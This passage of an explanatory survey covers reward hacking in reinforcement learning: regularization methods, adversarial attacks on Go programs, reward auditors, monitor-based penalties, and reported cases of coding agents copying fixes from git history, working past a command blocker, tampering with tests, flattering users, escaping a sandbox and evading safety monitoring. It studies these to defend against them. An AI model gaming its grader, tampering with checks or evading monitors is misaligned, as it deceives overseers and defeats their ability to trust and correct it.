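| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
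| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |

With rule-based rewards, the penalty made the smaller model worse and hardly affected the larger one. With the judge, the larger model was useful only when trained with the penalty. Without it, policies learned to exploit the judge by adding extra brackets and new HTML tags.

However, the penalty does not always stop a model from exploiting its judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1 on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained against a larger judge. Evaluation by a stronger judge showed similar exploitation at every weight.

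Rule-based rewards can have loopholes too, and a very weak penalty for moving away from the starting model gives almost no protection against them. Deng and colleagues set the penalty's weight, β, to 0.001 throughout their experiment. With that weight, a policy that always used an exploit the starting model used one time in a thousand would lose only 0.007 points to the penalty.

### Moving the anchor, and avoiding steep rewards

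As a compromise, the trainer can periodically replace the reference policy with the current one, so that the policy can keep learning. In theory, these reference resets remove much of the protection against exploitation. Ackermann and colleagues show that training to the optimum in several stages, with a reset between them, is equivalent to training once with β divided by the number of stages. In the worked example with β = 0.2, the exploit would reach 3% after one stage, 52% after two and 99.9% after four.

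In practice, resets did better than this suggests. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used a separate gold reward model to compare the results with reference summaries. For a Pythia model with one billion parameters, resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed value of β did as well. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary KL penalty did as well as resets, with a win rate of 82.5% against 82.0% for resets.

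They think resets work because long training within each stage leads the policy to flat regions, where small changes to its parameters barely affect the reward. They reason that the true reward seldom differs much between two nearly identical answers. For example, if an extra bracket raises a judge's score from 1 to 5, the judge is probably wrong.

This led them to gradient regularization, which seeks out flat regions directly by maximising

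J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

Here J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ is the weight of the penalty. A large gradient means the reward is changing steeply. The trainer calculates the gradient twice, once at the current parameters and once after a tiny step, to find how to reduce it. In one experiment, this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which mattered little because generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

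On GSM8K, gradient regularization without a KL penalty beat both alternatives in all four settings. Its accuracy was 56.2% and 75.7% with rule-based rewards, and 41.0% and 67.8% with the judge. On general instructions, a three-billion-parameter model won 59.2% of comparisons with reference answers when trained with gradient regularization, 52.8% with a KL penalty, and 44.2% with neither. The advantage over KL was much smaller for a 0.5-billion-parameter model, which won 18.5% with gradient regularization and 16.9% with KL. When the researchers repeated the 1.5-billion-parameter experiment with different reward models, resets did slightly better than gradient regularization under the most accurate reward model.

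Gradient regularization depends on exploits lying where the proxy reward is steep. Ackermann and colleagues warn that if the proxy has a broad, flat region of wrong answers, the method could even lead the policy there. A loophole that works regardless of how the rest of the answer is worded might create such a region.

### Trusted directions for updates

Deng and colleagues restrict the directions in which training can move the model's parameters, rather than how far it can move them. They first train the model briefly on clean examples with supervised learning and find the main directions in which its parameters move. During reinforcement learning, they keep only the part of each update that lies along those directions. For example, if clean training moved two parameters in the direction (1, 0), an update of (3, 4) would become (3, 0).

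They chose this approach after comparing how the weights had changed by steps 20 and 80 of training. In a run without exploitation, the main directions of change at the two steps had a similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. In a run with exploitation, it was about 0.2 lower.

The trusted-direction projection method did far better than gradient regularization on the mathematics problems with a loophole. The number of directions is how many the trainer keeps, and the last three columns give the true reward.

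| Method | Peak | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Projection, 1 direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Projection, 5 directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Projection, 10 directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The peaks are all close together, so a developer who stopped ordinary training at the best moment would lose only 0.036 compared with the best projection. The main benefit of projection is that the developer doesn't have to find that moment. The evidence so far comes from one three-billion-parameter model and one planted loophole, and Deng and colleagues, who presented the work at an ICML workshop, call it preliminary. The method also needs clean examples that exercise the right skills. If the best honest solution requires a change that those examples don't require, projection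 will block that change along with the exploit.

### Penalising visited states

A small change in each action can lead to a very different outcome. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a policy that controls insulin for a simulated diabetic patient and whose proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has nearly the same action probabilities as a sensible one, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

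They therefore penalise differences in how often the new and base policies visit each state, or each state-action pair. They also replace KL divergence with the chi-squared (χ²) divergence, the average of μ/μ_base − 1 over the state-action pairs the new policy visits, where μ and μ_base are the new and base policies' visit frequencies for the same pair.

Chi-squared (χ²) divergence penalises behaviour that is rare under the base model much more heavily than KL divergence does. If a policy always uses an exploit that has a base probability of one in a thousand, the KL divergence is 6.9 and the χ² divergence is 999. If the base probability is one in a million, KL only doubles, while χ² rises to almost a million. A χ² penalty also helps with some heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier example, KL shrank towards zero as the errors became larger and rarer, but χ² would stay at about 100.

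Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (1/c) · (proxy gain − √((1 − c²) · χ²))

where c is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. Each gain is the improvement over the base policy, measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward. If c is 0.8, the proxy gain is 1 and χ² is 1, the true reward must improve by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward may have fallen.

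They tested the penalties in five settings, trying a range of weights for each. The table gives the median true reward with the best weight, and higher is better.

| Setting | No penalty | Base policy | KL on actions | Best penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.33 | −1.15 (χ²) |
| Pandemic | −29.57 | −12.26 | −12.20 | −10.24 (KL) |
| Glucose (thousands) | −599.0 | −72.6 | −73.4 | −47.6 (χ²) |
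| Tomato watering | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.33 | 9.17 (χ²) |
| RLHF | 9.16 | 16.37 | 16.81 | Same as on actions |

The ordinary KL penalty prevented the worst results in every task, but in the glucose and pandemic tasks the policy ended up performing about as well as it had at the start. Penalising changes in which states the policy visited allowed real improvement in both. Comparing visits mattered more than using χ² to do it, and in the pandemic task KL applied to visits did slightly better than χ².

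For a chatbot that writes a single answer, penalties on actions and on visits are equivalent, so the only remaining choice is between KL and χ². Their scores in the RLHF test were close, at 16.81 and 16.94. Laidlaw and colleagues expect visits to matter more for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, but they did not test this.

Penalising differences in how often the new and base policies visit each state is also harder to implement, because nobody can calculate those frequencies directly in a complex task. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the new policy's states from the base policy's, and use its output to set the penalty. The policy can learn to exploit that network's mistakes, so they keep retraining the network as the policy changes.

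## Adversaries and repairs to the grader

Laidlaw and colleagues retrained a network as the policy changed, so the policy's target kept changing too. The same happens in games with self-play, because the opponent improves along with the player. Developers of language models have tried to make the grader respond in a similar way by retraining reward models, training a second network to catch exploits, and repairing tests and coding environments.

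### Why an exploit fades in self-play

In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose that a rush, an early attack in a strategy game, wins 80% of the time against players who start by building up their economy, but only 20% of the time against players who prepare a defence. While every opponent builds up its economy, training makes the rush more common. But the opponents are also learning, and losing trains them to defend. Once half of them defend, the rush wins 50% of games, and once three-quarters do, it wins 35%. In the earlier example with a fixed grader, by contrast, the exploit scored 1 however often the policy used it.

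Self-play can also cycle through strategies without improving. If building up an economy beats defending, for example, players may move from economy to rush to defence and back to economy. The usual remedy is to keep playing against older versions, as OpenAI Five did in 20% of its games. In fictitious self-play, each new policy learns the best response to an even mixture of all earlier ones. In theory, this mixture converges to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy. Training a large neural network only approximates this process.

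### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II has many such cycles, so Vinyals and colleagues trained AlphaStar in a league of agents with different roles. Agents received 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and the main agents sometimes got extra rewards for following human strategies.

| Agent | Number | Opponents | Reset to the policy that imitates people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 3 | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), and past exploiters and players it can no longer beat (15%) | Never |
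| Main exploiter | 3 | Current main agents, or their earlier versions if it rarely wins | After beating all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit |
| League exploiter | 6 | All past players | 25% chance after beating all of them in more than 70% of games, or after a time limit |

An exploiter only has to find a weakness, even if it plays badly in general. The main agents then learn to fix that weakness. The resets encourage exploiters to look for a new weakness rather than refine their attack on the last one.

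To avoid wasting games on opponents it already beats, a main agent picks past players with a probability proportional to

(1 − x)^p

where x is its chance of beating that player and p controls how strongly it prefers hard opponents. If p is 2 and the agent beats three past players 90%, 50% and 20% of the time, it plays them in about 1%, 28% and 71% of these games. An even mixture would give a rare but effective counter-strategy little weight among hundreds of players. The full league produced almost 900 players in 44 days.

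Vinyals and colleagues tested the league's parts in a simplified setup with one map and one of the game's three races. The last column measures how hard the whole league is to exploit.

| League | Elo rating of main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

On the usual Elo scale, the gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 84% of games against the weaker agent.

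A separate comparison shows why a rating alone can mislead. Pure self-play reached a rating of 1,519, almost as high as the 1,540 for a mixture of self-play and games against past players. But the pure self-play agent had forgotten how to beat some old opponents. Its lowest win rate against any of its own past versions averaged 46%, compared with about 70% for the mixture.

In the full run, the main exploiters did worse over time, which suggests that weaknesses in the main agents were becoming harder to find. The main agents also did better against separate test agents that followed particular human strategies. These tests don't show how AlphaStar would fare against someone who could study it. Vinyals and colleagues note that its rated games, which it played under anonymous accounts, don't measure how exploitable it is under repeated play. Dave Churchill, an outside AI researcher, thought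 AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen (Garisto, 2019).

### Randomised games in Dota 2

OpenAI Five's developers varied the game as well as the opponent, though they used no exploiter agents. During training, they randomly changed heroes' starting attributes, such as level, health and speed, and varied which heroes played together. They also started Roshan, a powerful creature, with anything from almost no health to full health. If agents had met only a healthy Roshan early in training, they would have learned to stay away. Meeting a weak one let them discover that killing it was worthwhile.

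Berner and colleagues wanted this variety to help the agents explore and to prepare them for the unfamiliar situations that human players create. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes a later method, MAESTRO, that chooses the environment and the opponent together, because an opponent may be hard to beat only in certain environments.

Randomisation makes exploits that depend on one exact setup less reliable. For example, moving the targets in every CoastRunners race might have stopped the boat from circling in the lagoon, but it would not have corrected the reward.

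### A superhuman Go program that loses to a weak player

KataGo is an open-source Go program trained much like AlphaZero, and it plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program solely to beat KataGo.

Their adversary could only place stones or pass, like any player. It learned from games against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query KataGo's network to predict its replies. The first version got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and this adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

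They repeated the attack against this protected version and found a deeper weakness. The new adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Against the original KataGo, the adversary won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions, or "visits", per move. With ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The attack used about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

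Yet the adversary loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

KataGo's reward was correct, so this is a weakness in a player rather than an exploited reward. But the adversary trained against a frozen KataGo, much as a language model trains against a frozen reward model, and in both cases training finds situations that the fixed network misjudges. Ordinary self-play had not exposed the error, probably because both sides misjudged rings and so were unlikely to try to capture one.

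KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of training games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which the attack was under way. This nearly stopped the original adversary, but after further training it won again with a variation on the same trick. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, an attacker and a defender took turns learning for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the old design was causing the weakness.

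| Defence | Attack trained against it | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ring | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| Training on ring positions, to May 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, to December 2023 | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, to December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
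| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" attack was new. It leads KataGo to give up two stones needlessly, and a rule against repeating positions then prevents it from capturing one in return.

The defences made attacks harder. The fresh attacker that won 81% of games against the nine-round defender won only 4% when the defender used 4,096 visits. But training this attacker took less than 5% of the computation used to train the defender. The defender could usually beat every attacker it had trained against, but it still lost to new ones that used slightly different rings. To a person, these rings look much the same and are equally easy to deal with.

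Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack takes little computation. Finding new attacks was the bottleneck in their nine rounds and took 18 times as much computation as defending. They suggest more efficient ways of finding attacks, more varied opponents, and defenders that keep learning while under attack.

These results call for caution about Antonoglou's recollection that further self-play removed AlphaGo's blind spots. It may have removed the known ones, but KataGo was trained with the same approach and still had a blind spot that nobody had exploited in years of public use. Wang and colleagues' adversary also won a few games against two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without having trained against them.

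### Retrained reward models and ensembles

A language model's grader doesn't improve after being exploited unless somebody retrains it. The most direct way to do this is to sample answers from the current policy, have people compare them, retrain the reward model on those comparisons and continue training the policy. The InstructGPT paper describes this cycle, although most of its comparisons used answers from models not yet trained with reinforcement learning.

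Fresh samples help because they contain the policy's latest exploits. If the policy has learned to write five paragraphs of apology, the old comparisons may not include such an answer, but the new ones will, and labelers can mark it down. Gao and colleagues' formula suggests how much this might help under ideal conditions, but the benefit depends on labelers recognising the exploit. If they too prefer a confident wrong answer, retraining will reinforce the error.

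Another approach is to train several reward models and combine their scores. Suppose one of five models overrates an answer by 3 points and the others score it correctly. The average is then only 0.6 points too high, and taking the lowest score removes the error. But if all five learned from the same comparisons, in which longer answers usually won, they may all overrate a long answer by 3 points, in which case neither the average nor the minimum removes the error.

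*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared both approaches with its own method. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, gaming means cheating on visible software tests, and the last column is the share of programs that passed hidden tests.

| Method | Sycophancy | Answer length (tokens) | Gaming | Hidden tests passed |
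|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Retraining on answers that reward models disagree about | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Retraining on answers from a model trained to exploit | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
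| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The ensemble reduced every kind of exploitation but left gaming at more than ten times its original rate. Looking for disagreement between reward models misses the errors they share, as averaging them does. Retraining on answers from a model that was looking for exploits worked better, much as exploiters helped AlphaStar's main agents.

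### An auditor trained against a hacker

Adversarial Reward Auditing trains two models against each other while the reward model stays frozen. The Hacker is a language model trained to get high scores from the reward model without being detected. The Auditor is a small network that estimates the probability that an answer is genuine. Its input is the reward model's internal activations, the numbers from which the reward model computes its final score, rather than the text of the answer.

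The Auditor needs examples of both kinds. Genuine ones are answers that people preferred, after a check against a task-specific measure. For exploits, Beigi and colleagues select the Hacker's answers with a suspicion score:

S = (1 − C) · G

G is how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred answer, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected answers' scores. C measures how closely the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected answer in the same direction as the preferred answer does, in the reward model's activations. If the rejected, preferred and Hacker's answers score 1, 2 and 4, then G is 2. The suspicion score is 1.8 if C is 0.1, but only 0.2 if C is 0.9, because the answer then looks like a better version of what people wanted.

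The Hacker's reward is the reward model's score plus a bonus for evading detection by the Auditor, minus a KL penalty to keep its text plausible. The Auditor also keeps training on old exploits it had missed, so it doesn't forget them. Beigi and colleagues compare this to fictitious play.

In the second stage, an ordinary policy trains on

r′ = r · A^γ

where r is the reward model's score, A is the Auditor's estimate that the answer is genuine, and γ sets how severe the correction is. Among high-scoring answers, the Auditor gave genuine ones an average of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. With γ = 2, answers with those estimates would keep about 79% and 4% of their reward. The reward model itself could barely distinguish the two groups, with average scores of 0.91 and 0.89.

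Even at the best settings, the Auditor's error rates ranged from 4.4% to 8.6%, depending on the task and the type of error. It also did worse on unfamiliar exploits. An Auditor trained only on sycophancy reduced gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on gaming reduced it to 19.6%.

Beigi and colleagues argue that retraining a reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, whereas the Auditor works throughout training. But they freeze the Auditor before the second stage, so the corrected reward is also fixed. They expect it to keep working because the Hacker searched harder for ways to evade it than an ordinary policy would. In their experiments, the policy's true performance held up much better than with the uncorrected reward. But KataGo's nine-round defender had also trained against opponents that were trained to beat it, and a new one still beat it. A stricter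 test would be to freeze the Auditor and train a new Hacker against it.

### Hidden and varied tests

For tasks that a program can check, developers can withhold details of the check from the policy. Special-casing a visible test, as in the earlier sorting example, fails if the grader uses other inputs.

Drawing new inputs at random for every rollout goes further, because the policy can't memorise them over many training steps. A shortcut that gives the right output for 90% of inputs passes all of 20 random tests only 12% of the time, so doing the task properly is usually a better way to earn the reward. But a shortcut that fails on only one input in a thousand still passes all 20 tests 98% of the time, so somebody has to think of the rare failures and test for them.

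The policy must also not be able to alter the tests that grade it. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which measures whether coding agents can keep building on their own code, runs its checks on a copy of the agent's files in a separate, isolated container. An agent that damages its own copy of a test therefore doesn't affect the grader. Most checks also retest features from earlier steps, so an agent generally can't pass a new step by breaking old work. When the task is to make code faster, the reward is the product of two pass-or-fail scores, one for correctness and one for speed, so a program that instantly returns nonsense earns zero.

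Tests are hidden to prevent cheating, but they can reward it if they require something that the instructions don't mention. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the Qwen team at Alibaba, describes tests that required the output to contain a typo from the original code. An honest programmer would almost certainly fail such a test, while an agent that had found the original solution would pass.

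The Qwen team built an automated judge that explores each task's files and decides whether the instructions are clear and whether the tests match them. Its best version had an F1 score of 81% against human labels for whether the tests match the instructions, where 100% would mean no false alarms and no misses. Tasks that a model never solved were much more likely to be faulty than tasks it often solved. Removing faulty tasks from training improved results on two of three programming benchmarks and made little difference on the third.

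### Closing loopholes in coding environments

Many training tasks for coding agents come from real bugs on GitHub. The developer restores the project to its state before the repair and asks the agent to fix the bug. But the project's version history in Git may still contain the repair, so an agent can copy it instead of working out the answer.

The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model's tendency to search a project's history for future changes during reinforcement learning. The developers found this tendency in an experiment with Qwen3-32B by counting commands that list the whole history, such as "git log --all". They removed the history from their training environments and report that their own model then showed no such exploitation.

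Cleaning the projects was not enough for the 80-billion-parameter model described in the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026). The Qwen team removed the links to GitHub, along with branches and tags that might reveal the repair, but later in training, agents tried to reconnect the project to GitHub, copy it again or download its history with other programs. Cutting off internet access would have stopped this, but agents needed it to install software and read documentation.

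The developers therefore added a blocker that rejects any command containing both a link to a code repository and a word associated with network access, such as "git", "curl" or "wget", and returns an explanation to the agent. The report plots scores on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified during training, with and without the blocker. As the agent became more capable without the blocker, it learned to retrieve the correct solution with various Git commands. When the blocker was in place, attempts grew from an average of 50 turns to 130, which the developers interpret as a new ability to work on long tasks.

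In the run without the blocker, some of the rise in score comes from copied repairs, so the score no longer measures how well the agent can fix bugs. Taking more turns is only indirect evidence of honest work, since an agent could use them to look for another loophole. The developers say they inspected rollouts by hand and that the blocker "effectively eliminated" the exploitation, but they give no rate.

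The blocker is also a fixed rule about the text of commands, so an agent might get past it by writing a short program that assembles the link from pieces. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) found that the records of leading coding models in November 2026 still contained commands that search for future changes.

*The Verification Horizon*, a later paper from the Qwen team, supports the view that cleaning the environment has a limited effect. It reports how often another Qwen model behaved suspiciously in cleaned training environments and how often the suspicious attempts passed.

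| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 100% | 60.0% |
| Searching the project's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Fitting the code to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Tampering with the program that runs the tests | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The team concludes that cleaning reduced the advantage of several known exploits, but that actively looking for solutions still gave an advantage. These findings are correlations. An agent may tamper with tests mainly when it is already failing, so a low pass rate when it tampers doesn't prove that tampering is useless. For the remaining exploits, the team added a monitor with penalties and updated its list of suspicious behaviours after each interval of training.

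For web pages, the team changed what the grader looks at. Its earlier judges read the code and looked at screenshots, and models learned to raise their scores by writing ever longer code. The new grader plans actions, such as clicking buttons and filling in forms, and carries them out in a real browser. A judge model then scores recordings of what happened, along with the code, so padding the code does little to raise the score of a page whose buttons don't work. With this grader, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher.

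*The Verification Horizon* concludes from such cases that no fixed reward function can stay effective as the policy becomes more capable, so the two must develop together. The coding examples support this as practical advice, but it is too strong as a general law, because a correct proof checker doesn't need to change when the prover improves. The paper also calls reward exploitation inevitable, citing Skalse and colleagues, but their theorem shows only that exploitation is possible for almost any proxy.

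### Where the analogy with self-play fails

The rules of Go determine the reward for both KataGo and the adversary, so the winner is certain when the adversary captures KataGo's ring of stones. KataGo's developer can therefore add the lost position to training and be sure that it shows a mistake.

A policy and an auditor have no such shared result. Suppose a policy writes a persuasive medical answer with a subtle error, and labelers prefer it to a correct but hesitant one. The auditor learns to treat such answers as genuine, and the policy learns to write more of them. Both do well by their own measures, so nothing in the game pushes either to change, although the user is worse off. More rounds would make the policy better at producing answers that labelers prefer, but those answers would become more accurate only where the labels are right.

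The auditor and the policy also shouldn't be pure opponents, as two Go players are, because developers want the policy to earn a high reward when its work is good. An auditor trained only to keep rewards low could reject everything, which would block every exploit but teach the policy nothing. Beigi and colleagues avoid this by also training the Auditor to recognise good answers, which again requires reliable labels.

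The analogy works better when others can check the result of an attack. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes self-play in which one language model writes prompt injections (malicious instructions placed in material that another model reads) and a second model learns to resist them. An attack that fails a validity check earns no reward. The defender's resistance to separate test attacks rose almost steadily during training. However, some attackers settled on a narrow set of tricks, and practice against similar attacks can give little protection from a new one, as KataGo's defences showed.

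In self-play, an opponent that loses changes at the next update, but a coding environment usually stays the same until a person notices an exploit and writes a repair. In the meantime, the policy keeps learning the exploit. Automated reviewers can shorten this delay, but they are graders too, and the policy may learn to exploit their mistakes.

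## Penalising, filtering or reframing attempts that exploit the reward

Developers often discover an exploit only after a policy has started using it, and then have to decide what to do with the rollouts that contain it. For the CoastRunners boat, this decision would have affected only how well it raced, because its network was trained only on the game and circling for points could not teach it anything about honesty. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about cheating and the kind of people who cheat, so rewarding it for faking a test result may also change how it behaves in situations unrelated to tests.

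### How cheating can spread

Training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour can lead to worse behaviour elsewhere, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The first evidence came from supervised training. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts a 2025 experiment in which researchers trained language models on examples of insecure code written without warning the user. The models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

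In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for the same effect in reinforcement learning, using coding environments from Anthropic's own training. The researchers first gave the model hints about ways to cheat. Learning to use these exploits also made it more likely to lie and to sabotage work, as The Decoder reports. After further training with RLHF, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in coding tasks, so a developer who tested it only in conversation would have missed the problem.

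Because of the hints, this experiment can't show how often a model would discover such exploits by itself. It is better evidence about what happens once a model has learned to cheat.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a related experiment in which the company trained a model of its large Opus class on 80 real environments that models had exploited during actual training runs or that reviewers had found to be exploitable. The resulting model sought reward and was willing to take harmful actions for a high score. In simulations, it broke out of its sandbox (an isolated test computer) and attacked the simulated systems of its developer and other organisations. It also tampered with its reward function, advised on making biological weapons when this would satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so that it could cheat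 on a task.

Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the version of the model from before this training and on several of its public models. None misbehaved as much, which is good evidence that the 80 environments caused the change. But all 80 were exploitable, whereas most environments in normal training presumably are not, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much harm a few exploitable ones would do. Anthropic believes removing such environments is a major reason its public models behave better. It also found evidence that environments designed to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce both exploitation and reward-seeking.

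### What each remedy does to the update

Once a monitor flags a rollout as an exploit, the trainer can discard it, penalise it or reduce its influence on the update. The trainer can also keep the reward and change the prompt to permit what the model did.

Suppose GRPO samples eight programs for one problem. One solves the problem, two pass by rewriting the tests, and five fail. Passing earns 3.5 points and failing earns 0.5. The table shows the advantage for each kind of program under different treatments of the two exploits.

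| Treatment | Honest solution | Exploits | Wrong programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| Discard them | +2.24 | No update | −0.45 |
| Subtract 3 points | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Subtract 6 points | +1.88 | −1.46 | +0.21 |
| Halve their reward | +2.26 | +0.55 | −0.67 |
| Change the prompt | +1.29 | +1.29 | −0.77 |

Discarding the exploits keeps them from being reinforced but doesn't directly discourage them. A penalty of 3 points discourages an exploit as much as a wrong program. Doubling that penalty lowers the group's average so much that wrong programs score above it and are encouraged as a side effect. Halving the reward isn't enough here, since the exploits still earn more than average.

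Changing the prompt to allow the exploit leaves the rewards unchanged. The update still makes the exploit more likely when the prompt allows it, but the developer hopes that this behaviour won't carry over to prompts without that instruction.

### Discarding rollouts, examples and days of training

Discarding the exploits that a monitor catches can reinforce the ones it misses more strongly. If the monitor catches only one of the two exploits in the example, the other gets an advantage of +1.58, which is more than it would have received with no monitor, because fewer high-scoring programs remain in the group.

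Developers can also filter earlier, by removing examples of exploitation from the supervised data before reinforcement learning begins. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a set of experiments on exploitation in small coding tasks, compares this approach with three remedies applied during reinforcement learning. The experiments used a version of Qwen2.5-7B that had learned to exploit from its supervised examples. All three remedies brought exploitation below 20%. When the bad examples were removed beforehand, exploitation stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning and the true reward reached about 0.78. Filtering has to be done only once, but developers still need a way to recognise the bad examples.

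Anthropic has discarded stretches of training in which a model learned to exploit its reward. In February 2026, its developers noticed that Mythos Preview, which was still in training, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to raise its score on a reward meant to encourage honesty. The developers went back to a copy of the model from three days earlier, changed the environments and resumed training.

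By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems ranging from exploitable rewards to broken tasks, and reinstated them only after repairs. The process still let some faulty environments through, partly because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In a later assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says that reducing exploitation becomes harder as models advance, and that its pre-release tests had not revealed how severe the misalignment was.

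### How large a penalty has to be

A penalty works only if exploiting becomes less rewarding than trying honestly, and that depends on how good the monitor is. Let p be the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, R the share of exploits that the monitor catches and f the share of honest attempts that it wrongly flags. If the penalty is w times the reward for passing the tests, honest attempts earn more on average when

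w(R − f) > 1 − p

Suppose passing is worth 3 points, a program that runs earns another 0.5, and the penalty is also 3 points, so w is 1. If the monitor is right 90% of the time and honest attempts succeed 35% of the time, an exploit earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average, and an honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25. If the monitor is right only 70% of the time, the exploit earns 1.4 and the honest attempt 0.65. With a penalty half as large, the exploit would earn more even under a perfect monitor, because w(R − f) would be 0.5, which is less than 1 − p = 0.65.

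These rewards and the 90% example come from Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on programming problems where the model could overwrite the function that ran the tests, and repeated every experiment ten times. They count a run as exploiting if exploits outnumber correct answers or if the model stops giving useful answers altogether.

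*Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, had already reported encouraging results from a similar comparison using the same model. In one task the model could overwrite the tests, and in another it was rewarded for flattery. The best remedies matched the performance of models trained without a loophole and did not significantly increase exploitation. However, imperfect monitors caused difficulties, and results varied between runs.

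As with other graders, a monitor's random errors do less harm than errors the policy can learn to exploit. Wong and colleagues made artificial monitors with 90% or 70% accuracy by flipping correct labels at random. These did as well as or better than two real monitors of equal or higher accuracy: a language-model judge and a probe, which is a small network that reads the policy's internal activations. With either real monitor, most runs still ended in exploitation. The language-model judges tested all had similar accuracy before training, so a test on a fixed set of examples would not have shown which would still work once the policy adapted to them. After training with the strongest judge, GLM 5.1, the policy solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% after training with the original judge.

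As the formula predicts, small penalties did not prevent exploitation. Large ones worked better, but with the largest penalties, which were scaled to the monitor's score, the model ended up giving only wrong answers in 40% of runs. This may be partly because a heavy penalty gives ordinary wrong answers an advantage, as in the example above.

Easier problems also reduced exploitation, because they raise p. When the model could already solve 49% of the training problems, rather than 20%, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in exploitation fell from 100% to 60%, and exploitation started about 70 steps later. Doubling the length of the runs on easier problems made little difference, so easier problems seem to have prevented some exploitation rather than only delaying it.

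### Rewarded flattery and invented facts

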